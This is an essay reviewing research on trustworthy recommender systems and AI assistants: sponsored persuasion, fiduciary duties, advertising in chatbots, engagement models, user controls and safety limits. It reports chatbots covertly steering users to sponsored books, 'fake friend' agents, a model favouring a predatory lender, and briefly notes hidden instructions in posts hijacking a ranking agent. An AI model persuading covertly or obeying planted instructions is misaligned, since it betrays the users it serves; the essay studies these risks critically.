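Engineers' standards for trustworthy recommendation tend to omit loyalty to the user. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 studies and organises the subject under robustness, fairness, explainability, factuality, controllability and privacy. It defines a trustworthy recommender as one that deserves trust and fits human values, but a system could do well on all six and still favour whoever pays its owner.

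### Disclosed motives

Perhaps an adviser needn't be loyal to the people it advises, as long as they know whose interests it serves. This often works with a human salesperson. A customer who knows about the commission can discount the salesperson's enthusiasm and ask about a cheaper product.

It worked much less well in Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026). The researchers had 2,012 American e-book readers choose a book from a large catalogue, using either a search engine or one of five chatbots. They had randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing blindly would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. Each participant's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that really were, or zero if they noticed no promotion. The table shows the average score.

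| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

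The warning and labels made no statistically significant difference to what people chose. The study was designed to detect differences of about 10 percentage points, so the labels may have helped a little. But even with them, people chose sponsored books more than twice as often as with the search engine.

The chatbots' methods suggest why. Customers chose sponsored books most often when the chatbot added caveats to the other books or described them flatly. Lavish praise was nearly universal, so the researchers couldn't tell whether it helped. Customers can't tell from a label on one book that the chatbot is being unfair to the other four. They would need to know how the conflict of interest had shaped the whole conversation, which is much harder to put on a label.

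The chatbots that hid their intentions persuaded fewer people than the open persuaders did, but they were harder to detect. They still persuaded far more people than the search engine did.

### Consent that can be withdrawn

Suppose Alice asks an assistant to remind her about her French whenever she opens Sharely after eight. She knows what the assistant will do, has her own reasons for wanting the reminders, and can turn them off, so they are hardly an intrusion, even if they may annoy her.

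People can also agree to some disloyalty. Accepting advertisements in exchange for a free service is a reasonable bargain, and newspaper readers have long made similar ones. But the bargain has to have terms. When OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, it reserved the right to add new "formats, objectives and buying models" (quoted in Battelle's *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, 2026). By August it had changed its advertising rules four times since March and was allowing some health and finance advertisements (Southern's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, 2026). Someone who accepted an advertisement for a meal kit under a recipe in February hasn't agreed to see one for a loan under a question about debt.

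Withdrawing consent may also achieve less than people expect. Users of X who switched to the chronological feed kept seeing the accounts they had followed while using the algorithmic feed. Consent is fully revocable only if leaving undoes most of what the system did, or at least gives people a practical way to undo it.

### Approval afterwards

People are sometimes glad afterwards of an influence they would have refused at the time. A drunk guest whose host keeps his car keys despite his protests will usually thank her in the morning. His thanks are some evidence that she was right, because she did nothing to affect his sober judgement.

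Bob's approval of the feed that made him a conspiracy theorist is much weaker evidence that its influence was good. Approval is evidence of good influence only if people are less likely to approve after bad influence. Suppose a system helps half the people it influences and harms the other half, and 90% of those it helps approve afterwards. If only 30% of those it harms approve, then learning that someone approves raises the chance that the system helped them from 50% to 75%. But if the system also teaches the people it harms to approve, so that 90% of them do, the chance stays at 50%. Such teaching is plausible if, as Brown argues, recommenders influence who people are as well as what they do.

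Approval can still count when the influence helped to produce it. A good music teacher shapes the taste by which the pupil later judges the lessons, and nobody thinks the pupil's gratitude is worthless. A better test is whether the approval survives when people learn how the influence worked and hear from others who reject it. Baier's similar test for trust itself is, roughly, that a trusting relationship is morally sound only if it could survive each side knowing what the other is relying on. Brandon's secret commission fails this test because it works only as long as Alice doesn't know about it.

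Salvi and colleagues ran a version of this test. Participants chose a book, then could keep it or take a dollar instead. The researchers then told them about the persuasion, revealed which books were sponsored, and offered the choice again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points among people a chatbot had tried to persuade, and by a statistically insignificant 1.2 points among those who had used the search engine. About a third had kept their book at first, so the 5-point drop means that, on balance, one in seven of them changed their minds. The drop was just as large among people who had seen the sponsorship labels all along, which suggests that they had learned little from the labels.

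Most people who had kept their book therefore stood by it, and the researchers see this as a sign of genuine conviction. But the conviction can't have been very strong, because more than 60% of each group had initially taken the dollar, even though the books sold for $3 to $10. Keeping a book also isn't the same as approving of the sales pitch.

### Duties like a doctor's

The law has long required fiduciaries to put another person's interests first within some area, as a trustee must for the beneficiary of a trust. Doctors and lawyers owe duties of this kind to the people they advise, partly because those people have to tell them sensitive things and can't easily judge their work. In 2016, the legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed that online companies holding large amounts of personal data should count as "information fiduciaries". The companies could still make money, but they couldn't use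 what they know about people against those people.

Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that the managers of such companies already owe duties to shareholders. When a platform earns money by holding attention and selling advertisements, the interests of users and shareholders will often conflict, and managers can't be loyal to both. They also doubted that anyone could enforce duties to users at such a scale, and feared that the reassuring label would head off stronger measures.

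A statute could resolve this conflict by ranking users first. Managers' duties to shareholders don't entitle them to break other laws, and a hospital company's doctors owe loyalty to their patients even though the company has investors. The more serious problem is how much Telos would have to change. A hospital can forbid its doctors to take bribes and otherwise carry on as before, but putting users first might require Telos to give up the way it makes most of its money. Some people would welcome that, but it is a much bigger change than the word "fiduciary" suggests.

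Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, defends a narrower proposal, which covers companies whose AI assistants people use over long periods. A company has fiduciary duties only if it has control over a user's interests and has undertaken to act for that user. Control alone isn't enough, since employers have that too. Lange thinks a company can give this undertaking through design. A company that makes its assistant seem attentive and concerned invites people to rely on it, and can't cancel that invitation in the small print. The proposal probably doesn't cover Sharely, which shows Alice posts without claiming to look after her.

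A company could try to get around this by making its assistant look and sound more like a shop. That might be a good thing, because customers would then know to be careful.

Lange derives four duties. *Loyalty* means not putting the company's interests ahead of users', and *care* means making informed decisions, which includes looking for harms that build up too slowly for users to notice. *Good faith* means changing the system only for purposes that fit the relationship, and *candour* means telling users what they need to know to protect themselves. A company can breach these duties without hurting anyone. A trustee who puts the trust's money into a business she profits from does wrong even if the investment succeeds, because nobody can rely on a judgement made under a conflict of interest.

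The company must remove a conflict of interest if it can. If it can't, it must stop the conflict from affecting its decisions, for example by separating the team responsible for engagement from the team that designs the assistant's behaviour, and by letting outsiders review the training. If that doesn't work, it must give up the activity. Lange thinks the second option is harder for AI companies than for financial advisers. An adviser's commission is separate from the advice, but an AI company may train its assistant to increase engagement. Separate teams might also achieve little if both report to an executive who needs the revenue. A company that watches for slow harms also has to observe its users more closely, which gives it more power over them. Even perfect loyalty to each user would do little to answer Benn and Lazar's complaint about unaccountable power.

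### An assistant that carries advertisements

*The Fake Friend Dilemma* describes a situation in which users trust an AI agent that seems supportive but pursues goals that conflict with theirs. The harms it lists include covert advertising, political propaganda, nudging and surveillance. A chat assistant can become a fake friend more easily than a feed can, because people explain their problems to it and it answers in a friendly voice.

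Advertising in AI assistants has grown quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's advertisements reached an annual revenue rate of $1 billion within 200 days. By October 2026, they were available in 89 countries, more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, and ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Google also runs advertisements in its AI answers (Southern, *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics*, 2026).

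Battelle writes that ChatGPT's advertisements were, at launch, sponsored links at the bottom of the chat. This is more like the neutral chatbot in the book experiment, which had no clear advantage over a search engine, than the persuasive one that tripled how often people chose sponsored books. The experiment shows how much a company could gain by letting its chatbot's answers favour advertisers, and how few users would notice. It isn't evidence that ChatGPT's answers do this, because the persuasive chatbots were following the researchers' instructions to promote the sponsored books.

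If the separation holds, an assistant's answers could meet the loyalty condition even if the advertisements it carries don't, much as in a good newspaper. But even a separate advertisement can exploit what people have confided. In its launch statement, as Battelle quotes it, OpenAI said it matches advertisements to the topic of the conversation, past chats and past responses to advertisements. Advertisers see only totals, such as the number of clicks. Suppose Alice tells the assistant that her evenings have become dull and that she has given up on French. A concert advertisement below the reply would repeat what Sharely did, except that the system wouldn't have to guess her mood from her scrolling.

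OpenAI has been testing advertisements that appear while ChatGPT is working on a reply, according to Schoon's *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (2026). Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, describes a custom language model that interprets what a user wants over several turns of conversation and runs the auctions for advertising space. Such a system may be more competent than any feed at choosing relevant advertisements. But Alice would still learn from an "advertisement" label only that someone had paid, not which of her remarks had prompted the advertisement.

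Users can sometimes protect themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations with twelve language models and found that adding a request of roughly two dozen words removed the sponsorship effect in all of them, except when the sponsored product was harmful. Those cases matter most, because Wu and colleagues had found that GPT-5.1 recommended a sponsored predatory lender 71% of the time. The request also helps only people who think of making it, and someone who trusts an assistant in Nguyen's sense has stopped wondering whether they need to make it.

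## What should a recommender aim at, and how much should users control?

To deserve its users' trust, a platform has to find out what they want, and most platforms infer this from what people do. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show how this inference can go wrong even if the company's only aim is to make its users happy. They compare the platform to a party host who refills the crisp bowl after seeing a guest nearly empty it. The guest may love crisps, or may be hoping that somebody will take the bowl away.

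### When more watching means less benefit

In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app at all, taking into account how long the impulsive self is likely to keep the user there. The model treats the reflective self's benefit as the user's real benefit.

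Four numbers determine what happens. Each item is worth *v* while the reflective self is still interested, and the same time spent elsewhere is worth *W*. After each item, the reflective self wants to continue with probability *q*, and the impulsive self insists on continuing with probability *p*. On average:

items watched = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

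The first term in each line covers the part of the session the user wanted. The second covers the overrun, when she gets nothing from the items and loses the time. If the net benefit would be negative, she stays away.

Suppose that a video is worth 2 to Alice and her time elsewhere is worth 1. The figures are invented.

| Version of the feed | *q* | *p* | Videos watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
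| Original | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Videos that interest her for longer | 0.93 | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| More tempting videos | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 6 |
| Still more tempting | 0.90 | 0.90 | 19 | 1 |
| More tempting again | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

The company sees only how many videos she watches, so it can't tell the second version from the third, although one raises her benefit by 4 and the other lowers it by 4. If it keeps making the videos more tempting, its viewing figures rise until she quits. In this example, the feed that maximises watching leaves her with no benefit.

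In the model, temptation isn't always bad. If the more tempting videos are also better, how much people watch and how much they benefit can rise together for a while before diverging. So a platform can't solve the problem just by removing whatever people find hard to resist.

The main result doesn't depend on treating the reflective self as the real one. Whichever self deserves more weight, the length of a session doesn't show how much each got out of it. One could object to favoring the reflective self, since someone who resolves to watch only lectures may be too hard on herself, and an hour of comedy after a bad day may do her more good.

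Companies therefore need other evidence. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) sorts the options into three groups: changing how the system selects items, offering users controls and ways to give feedback, and managing trade-offs between different people and different values.

### Asking people

The most direct change to selection is to ask users about individual items and train the system to predict their answers. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how the company does this for Facebook's short videos:

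1. It picks viewing sessions at random and asks how well the video matches the user's interests, on a scale from 1 to 5.
2. It weights the answers to correct for who saw the question and who replied, and reduces each to a yes or a no.
3. It trains a small model to predict the answer for any user and video. The model's inputs include the main system's existing predictions, such as the chance of a like.
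4. It adds the predicted answer to the formula that scores each video, so that a probable yes gives a modest boost and a probable no pushes the video down.

When Meta's earlier rule of thumb identified a video as a good match, users agreed 48.3% of the time. The new model raised this to 63.2%. In a test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

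The main practical difficulty is that hardly anyone answers. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, which asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" once someone has watched seven seconds or half of it. The question appears on about 0.5% of views, and fewer than 2% of those get a click, so there is less than one answer for every 10,000 views. To stop clicks and watch time from outweighing the answers, the engineers trained a separate part of the network on the answers, then trained the main ranking to move towards its predictions. In a seven-day test on two parts of the service, satisfied answers rose by 0.9% and 0.5%, and dissatisfied ones fell by 0.7% and 1.1%. Watch time rose by about half a percent.

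Surveys have a deeper weakness, because people can also answer them on impulse. Halfway through an evening of videos she had meant to avoid, Alice could truthfully say that the last one satisfied her and matched her interests. She might answer differently the next morning, though even fewer people would probably reply to a survey then.

The wording of survey questions also matters. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, five of which already used such surveys. Participants found "worth your time" too low a bar, since people gave nearly everything four or five out of five. One platform said its predictions of people's answers typically correlated at only about 0.2 with the actual answers.

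It is also unclear what companies would do if they had to choose between satisfaction and engagement. Meta and Kuaishou both report that engagement rose, so neither faced that choice. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026), which tries to correct bias in satisfaction data, counts watch time, likes and return visits among its measures of user satisfaction, although surveys are needed precisely because watch time is not a good measure of it.

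There is some evidence that companies will accept a temporary loss. Cunningham and colleagues cite a case in which YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time had fallen by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. Because watch time recovered, the case doesn't show how YouTube would have responded to a permanent loss.

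### Separating usefulness from temptation

Even if a platform knew which videos were good for Alice, it couldn't just show her the best ones, because she might not watch them. In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) mention that one of them ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight, when there was little else to do.

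They give each item two values for each user: its enrichment, meaning whatever the user really wants to get from it, and its temptation. Both affect what people choose. Their recommender picks the item with the highest value of:

chance she picks it × its enrichment + chance she doesn't × enrichment of what she would do instead

Here is an invented case with three videos. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that the chance Alice picks each one doesn't depend on her alternative.

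| Video | Enrichment | Chance she picks it | Result if the alternative is worth 0 | Result if the alternative is French, worth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-hour historical film | 10 | 0.10 | 1.0 | **8.2** |
| Popular science | 6 | 0.70 | **4.2** | 6.6 |
| Cats | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.35 |

If she would otherwise waste the evening, the system should show the science video, which is good enough and tempting enough. If she would otherwise study French, it should show the long film, mainly because she will probably ignore it and study. Adding the cat video would do harm, since she might pick it over something better.

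Anwar and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 simulated users, and it beat ranking by clicks, by ratings, by temptation alone and by enrichment alone. Ranking by clicks beat ranking by enrichment when the alternatives off the platform were worse than the videos, because it kept people away from those alternatives. Another test used real film ratings from MovieLens, but the researchers had to simulate which films the site had offered people, and they assumed that ratings reflected only enrichment. No real person used the system in these tests. A company would also need a strong reason to adopt software that sometimes works best when people ignore it.

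A team at Meta looks for usefulness in return visits instead. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, assume that a tempting session makes people likelier to come back for a short time, while a useful one has a weaker but longer-lasting effect:

rate of return = usual rate + pull of past temptation (fades quickly) + pull of past usefulness (fades slowly)

The software estimates both pulls from the timing of a user's visits and what she saw on each, then recommends whatever produces the slow one. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this data is enough to separate the two. Their experiments use only artificial data, and their model excludes long-term addiction. That exclusion is a serious gap because a habit also lasts, so the software could count Alice's most compulsive use as her most useful. Rewarding a system for visits over a long period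 also gives it more time to profit from changing people, which penalties on preference shifts are meant to prevent.

### What people agree on

The methods described so far are meant to identify what is good for one user. *Bridging* uses other people's reactions, favouring items approved by groups who usually disagree. Suppose 95% of left-wing readers and 25% of right-wing readers approve of one post, while 55% and 50% approve of another. The first has the higher average, 60% against 52.5%. A simple bridging rule that scores each post by the lower of its two approval rates ranks the second higher, by 50% to 25%.

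Some evidence suggests that this picks out better posts. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2020 internal Facebook study that found comments with a politically mixed following were of much higher quality and attracted less bullying. Twitter used a similar rule to choose which user-written corrections to display, and its researchers found that readers rated those corrections more helpful.

The effect on readers is less certain. In the trial by Stray and colleagues, two feeds measurably reduced polarisation, but the one that replaced political posts with bridging ones did not. With about 1,400 people using that feed, the trial could easily have missed a small effect. Bridging also has a limit, since two large groups can agree on something false or share a dislike of a third group. Someone must also decide which division to bridge, because a feed that brings left and right together may do nothing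 to bring young and old together.

Tournesol, a volunteer project, asks the public to compare two YouTube videos and say which one people should see more. Contributors can also compare the videos on criteria such as reliability. Software turns each contributor's comparisons into scores, then combines everyone's scores while limiting how much any one person can change the result. Asking for comparisons instead of star ratings avoids the problem that people give almost everything four or five stars.

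Contributors' comparisons come closer than clicks to a judgement that something is worth seeing. But the contributors are volunteers, so they may have unusual tastes, and they can compare only a tiny fraction of what people upload. They also mostly vote separately, whereas deliberation would require them to hear each other's reasons. In their 2022 synthesis, Stray and colleagues write that "There is more to democracy than voting systems" and point out that any such scheme has to settle whose preferences count and what people vote on.

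### Controls that few people touch

Designers find it hard to work out what people want, so perhaps users should set the feed themselves. Most platforms offer some controls, such as muting a topic or asking to see less of something. Cunningham and colleagues report that on most platforms, at most a few percent of users use any control other than following accounts. Research on Twitter in 2022 put the share of users who had opted out of the algorithmic feed at between 1% and 10%.

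Low use doesn't show that people are content, because many don't know that the controls exist or what they do. One platform increased participation as much as tenfold with prompts and more visible buttons. The default matters even more. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, only 0.72% of people chose to hide the number of likes on posts when they had to turn the setting on. When Meta turned it on for them, 35% left it on. That setting doesn't affect ranking, but people are probably not much keener to change how posts are ranked.

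Satisfaction with a control is poor evidence that it works. The 2022 synthesis describes one study in which users were happier with a system after getting controls whose effects were random. In another, users could actually change how varied their feed was, but their perception of its variety did not correlate with its real variety. Even when a slider works as described, a user's choice can be hard to interpret. Someone who asks for less football may or may not want to hear about a footballer's political protest, and may want less football only for this evening.

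Feedback buttons that few people use can still improve recommendations for people who never press them. In a Facebook analysis from 2022, negative reactions were about 0.5% as common as positive ones. When the company used the negative reactions to predict which posts people would dislike, the share of posts that users found worth their time rose by 3.3%, and inflammatory viral posts became 8–10% less common. But organised groups can press the same buttons to reduce the reach of their opponents' posts, so some platforms limit how much such signals count.

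### Teaching the algorithm by refusing

Many people try to control a feed by being careful about what they click on. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out mathematically what this requires. In one example, a listener wants calm music while she works but also likes a singer whose songs distract her. Suppose she listens for 60 minutes when she accepts the singer and 20 minutes when she accepts calm music. A system that maximises listening will keep offering the singer unless she accepts those offers less than a third of the time, since a third of 60 is 20.

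With each refusal, she gives up something she would have enjoyed, and the benefit comes later, so steering is worthwhile only for users who look far enough ahead. In the model, the other users end up serving the algorithm's aim, and the required horizon can be long. But adding a button that takes a little effort to press and brings no direct reward can shorten that horizon considerably, because pressing it reveals what the user prefers on reflection. This result is theoretical and assumes a system that responds perfectly to how users behave.

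A reset button, which clears the history the system has learned from, seems like an easier solution and would help someone whose tastes have changed. It would do less for the music listener, because the system would soon learn from the same impulses again. On a social network, it might also leave in place the accounts the old feed had led a user to follow.

### Instructions in plain words

Another option is to let people choose who ranks their posts. Bluesky already allows outsiders to build feeds, and a wider choice of rankers would reduce any one company's power over users, which was Benn and Lazar's main concern. But Kleinberg and colleagues point out that even a well-meaning browser plug-in would have to favour whatever holds people's attention if it had data only on their behaviour, so a new ranker needs other information as well as better motives.

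Language models could get that information from the user's own words. In a 2024 paper, Seth Lazar, Luke Thorburn, Tian Jin and Luca Belli make a moral case for language-model agents that find and select content by following ordinary-language instructions. They argue that present recommenders encourage mass surveillance, concentrate power and rely on crude evidence from behaviour. If a user could tell an agent what she wants, it would need much less data about her and could work for her instead of the platform. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) also proposes controlling recommenders with natural language.

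Alice might write, "Show me what my friends are doing, but don't tempt me out on the evenings I've set aside for French," which no slider could express. She would also write it only once, at a calm moment, whereas Shirali's music listener has to refuse the singer again and again.

Lazar and his co-authors acknowledge that the agent needs a supply of posts to choose from, costs much more to run than an ordinary ranking, and may misunderstand what people want. They also acknowledge that someone could hide instructions to the agent inside a post. Participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe questioned whether people who rarely press a button would write whole sentences. And if the agent's owner takes commissions, Alice still has an adviser that puts someone else's interests ahead of hers.

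*Compass* (2026) tries to reduce the effort for users. It puts short questions in a video feed, asking users what they would want on reflection, instead of having them set everything out at the start. It collects their answers on a page where they can edit them. It then keeps adjusting the feed towards those answers, because users' ordinary behaviour gradually pulls recommendations away from them. It also occasionally reminds users of their answers.

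Alice may still change her mind at nine in the evening. If she can cancel her instruction with one tap, it may help her as little as screen-time warnings helped the philosopher who happily dismissed them. But if she can't cancel it at all, she is stuck with a rule that may no longer suit her. A reasonable compromise would let her change the instruction whenever she likes but apply the change the next day. The delay, which she would have chosen herself, would protect her from a passing mood.

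### Explanations that steer

Explanations are supposed to help users judge what they see, but they can also serve other purposes. The 2022 synthesis lists seven possible aims, including showing how a system works, increasing trust and persuading people, and warns that these can conflict. For example, honestly explaining an unattractive method may well reduce trust.

In a recent test, explaining recommendations changed behaviour, though only slightly. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a five-week test on tens of millions of members of a streaming service, only some of whom were shown explanations. The explanations led to 0.2% more viewing of titles new to the member and 0.3% more visits in which the member found something to play. The explanations may be useful, as the researchers conclude, but the figures would be the same if they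 were merely good advertising. To tell the difference, the service would have to check whether people understood the recommendations better or were happier with what they had picked.

Hao Wang argued in 2022 that transparency can be a form of manipulation. When the owner of an algorithm discloses what it rewards, the disclosure sets standards of behaviour and makes them seem scientific, so people adopt them without much thought. For example, people who learn what raises their credit score start to change how they live to raise it. Something similar could happen on X, where anyone can learn from the published weights that provoking replies raises a post's ranking. Wang thinks opening up the algorithm isn't enough if the same people still decide what it rewards.

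In a 2023 reply, Klenk agreed that transparency can be manipulative but thought the argument he was answering used the wrong account of manipulation. That account ties manipulation to exploiting people's vulnerabilities. On Klenk's indifference account, what matters is why someone chose to disclose, so a company that would have published anything that increased viewing is manipulating people, even if every word it published is true.

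I think Klenk has the better account of when an explanation is manipulative, but Wang's worry still applies because it is about a company's power rather than its motives. A company could be completely sincere in explaining its scoring and still lead millions of people to organise their lives around a standard they had no part in choosing.

In practice, most explanations are too general to make either problem serious. Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, last updated in June 2026, says that several models work together to select videos and that their inputs "change frequently". This is true and worth publishing, but it wouldn't tell Alice why one video followed another. A more specific explanation might read, "People who have just seen party photographs are more likely to click on this advertisement in the evening." Few companies would want to print that, which suggests what is wrong with this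 kind of targeting. Brown wants recommenders to be both explainable and controllable. The two belong together because an explanation is of limited use to someone who can't then change anything.

### Which complaint does each measure answer?

A measure that satisfies one account of manipulation may leave another untouched.

| Measure | Account it answers best | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Survey-trained ranking | Trickery, if people mark down posts that misled or needlessly upset them | Distortions that they haven't noticed |
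| Separating usefulness from temptation | Noggle's later version, on which causing weakness of will is manipulation | Users still can't see how the system works |
| Bridging | Trickery, where a feed gives a false picture of the other side | Private moods such as Alice's |
| Public judgement, as in Tournesol | Indifference, since contributors pick videos they think people have reason to see | Their reasons may not be hers |
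| Controls and plain instructions | Covert influence, and indifference if she chose the rule for reasons of her own | Whatever the platform does within her rule |
| Explanations | Covert influence | Influence that works on people who know about it, as it did on Zaire |

Whether survey-trained ranking also answers the objection based on the indifference account depends on why the company uses it, as with Telos's weekly survey. Outsiders could learn something about the company's reasons by watching what it does when satisfaction rises and engagement falls.

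### Whose values?

Every measure in that table requires someone to decide what counts as useful, divisive or worth seeing. Critics can fairly ask why a company's engineers should make such decisions for billions of people.

A common argument is that recommender designers already make judgments about what deserves attention. For example, a simplified scoring formula that Brown quotes gives a like 1 point, a comment 3 and a share 10, and subtracts 7 for low-quality news and 10 for clickbait, each multiplied by its probability. The 2022 synthesis argues more generally that no method of combining people's preferences is neutral, so designers can't escape responsibility by saying that they only count votes.

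This answer is right, but it proves less than its defenders may hope. The man on the subway was bound to bump into somebody, but that didn't excuse pushing his rival off the train. Even if some values are unavoidable, it still matters which ones a company picks and whether users can overrule them. Cunningham and colleagues note that a company can also misuse surveys by trying different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial decision.

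The charge of manipulation is weakest when the designer helps a user pursue her stated aim. Anwar and colleagues let "enrichment" mean whatever people really want, so a user could count comedy as enriching. The charge is stronger when a platform promotes something for the good of society, such as posts that both parties approve of, because a user may reasonably not want the platform to reform her. In that case the company should at least tell her what it is promoting and let her turn the promotion off.

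Some cases remain hard even then. The 2022 synthesis raises the question of what a platform should do if it can infer that a user asking for diet videos has an eating disorder. Following her instructions may harm her, and appealing to what she would want on reflection doesn't help much, because the illness may have shaped that too. The platform could stop recommending such videos unprompted but still let her search for them, which would limit the harm without overruling her completely. But it would still have to infer from her behaviour that she was ill, and she might object that her health is none of its business.

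## How can a recommender be tested and monitored for harm?

A platform can describe a situation it never wants any user to be in, then work out how to prevent it, without trying to infer which users are ill. Safety engineers treat aircraft this way, and Liu and Dean (2022) applied the approach to recommenders in *Engineering a Safer Recommender System*. They trace some failures to the loop in which the system reacts to the user and the user reacts to the system. Each post may be harmless by itself, so a company that checks posts one at a time can miss these failures and needs safety limits on the whole loop.

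### What a controller needs

In engineering, a controller acts on a process, gets feedback and adjusts. Liu and Dean describe a recommender as controlling its user the way an autopilot controls a car. They admit that this language fits people badly, and they don't mean to endorse mind control. But it lets them compare a feed with machines that engineers know how to make safe.

| A controller needs | Autopilot | Feed |
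|---|---|---|
| A goal, including safety limits | Reach the destination without a collision | Get clicks without, say, making the user more depressed, which is hard to define |
| Actions that have an effect | Steering and braking | Choosing items, though users are also influenced by much else |
| A model of what it controls | Physics | No reliable equations for moods or beliefs |
| Feedback | Sensors, which engineers can add | Clicks and watch time, which are weak evidence of how anyone feels |

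In each failure they discuss, something on this list was missing or inadequate. In 2018 Facebook began favouring posts with long comments, hoping for healthier conversations, but the feed became more toxic. Its model of users was wrong. Long comments may have had little to do with anger until the new ranking amplified the connection. YouTube Kids relied on viewers to flag disturbing videos, but small children may not know that a video is disturbing or how to report it, so the feedback was inadequate.

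Liu and Dean's short paper proposes a research programme, not a working safeguard. Later researchers have mostly built mathematical models of parts of the feedback loop. In *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, Chee, Kalyanaraman and colleagues (2024) look for ways to balance clicks against harm when recommendations also change people's appetite for harmful content. In *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025) show that in their model, users who know they are being influenced can limit unwanted changes in their opinions by consuming less. People who feel too low to put the phone down are probably the least able to use that defence.

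### One hazard, worked through

The European Commission's press release *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* (November 2026) concerns one such hazard, in which users get an endless stream of videos about sadness, isolation or body image. TikTok calls the Commission's statements inaccurate, according to *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026).

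Suppose Alice loses her job and, one night on Sharely, watches a few videos about despair to the end. The software treats this as interest and shows her more. She watches those too, and none of the videos breaks any rule.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis is a standard method for such problems. As *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes it, engineers start with the loss they want to avoid, identify the hazards that could lead to it, turn each hazard into a constraint, and ask how the safeguards might fail. The following example shows how the method might apply to Alice, using invented numbers.

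| Step | Choice for Sharely |
|---|---|
| Loss to prevent | The feed makes Alice's mental health worse |
| Unsafe state | More than 10 of her last 40 videos were about despair, and she hadn't searched for them |
| Signal | A classifier labels every video, and the software keeps a running count |
| Limit | At most 6 such videos in any 40, and never two in a row |
| Action at the limit | For 24 hours, the feed recommends no more of them and ignores any time she spends on them. Search still works, and a note tells her where to find help |

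The limit is below the unsafe level because the classifier will miss some videos. It applies to the feed, so Sharely doesn't have to decide whether Alice is ill. Ignoring her watch time interrupts the loop. If Sharely only hid the videos, what she watched that night would still count as interest, and the videos could return the next day.

Analysts using this method then ask whether the action might be missing, wrong, late or too short. It would be missing if people began to discuss despair in slang that the classifier couldn't detect. It would be wrong if the software filled the gaps with extreme dieting videos, and late if the count updated only overnight. A day may also be too short. In *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (2026) ran test accounts on TikTok that searched for mental-health topics on the first day. Some accounts then skipped every video on those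 topics but were still getting some at the end of the week.

The classifier is another weak point. Jamie and colleagues used a language model to identify potentially harmful videos and compared it with a human annotator on a sample of 100. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its flags that are right with the share of harmful videos it finds, was 65%. If both kinds of error were equally common, about a third of its flags would be wrong and it would miss about a third of the harmful videos. Some mistakes are worse than others. *Recommending With, Not For* (2025) notes that recommenders may associate videos about recovering from an eating disorder with videos that promote one, so a crude limit could take away videos that were helping someone.

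### Rare dangers and false alarms

Some safeguards do require a judgement about the person. RankAid, which Díaz-Álvarez, Lara-Cabrera and colleagues (2026) present in *First, do no harm*, adjusts an ordinary ranking according to how vulnerable the user is:

new score = predicted interest − *α* × vulnerability × item's risk + *β* × vulnerability × item's comfort

Every quantity runs from 0 to 1, and scores can't fall below zero. The researchers set both weights, *α* and *β*, to 0.2. Suppose a bleak film has an interest of 0.70, a risk of 0.8 and a comfort of 0.2, while a comedy has an interest of 0.55, a risk of 0.1 and a comfort of 0.8. These films are invented for illustration. For a user with no vulnerability, the bleak film scores higher, at 0.70 against 0.55. For a user in extreme crisis, the comedy scores higher, at 0.69 against 0.58.

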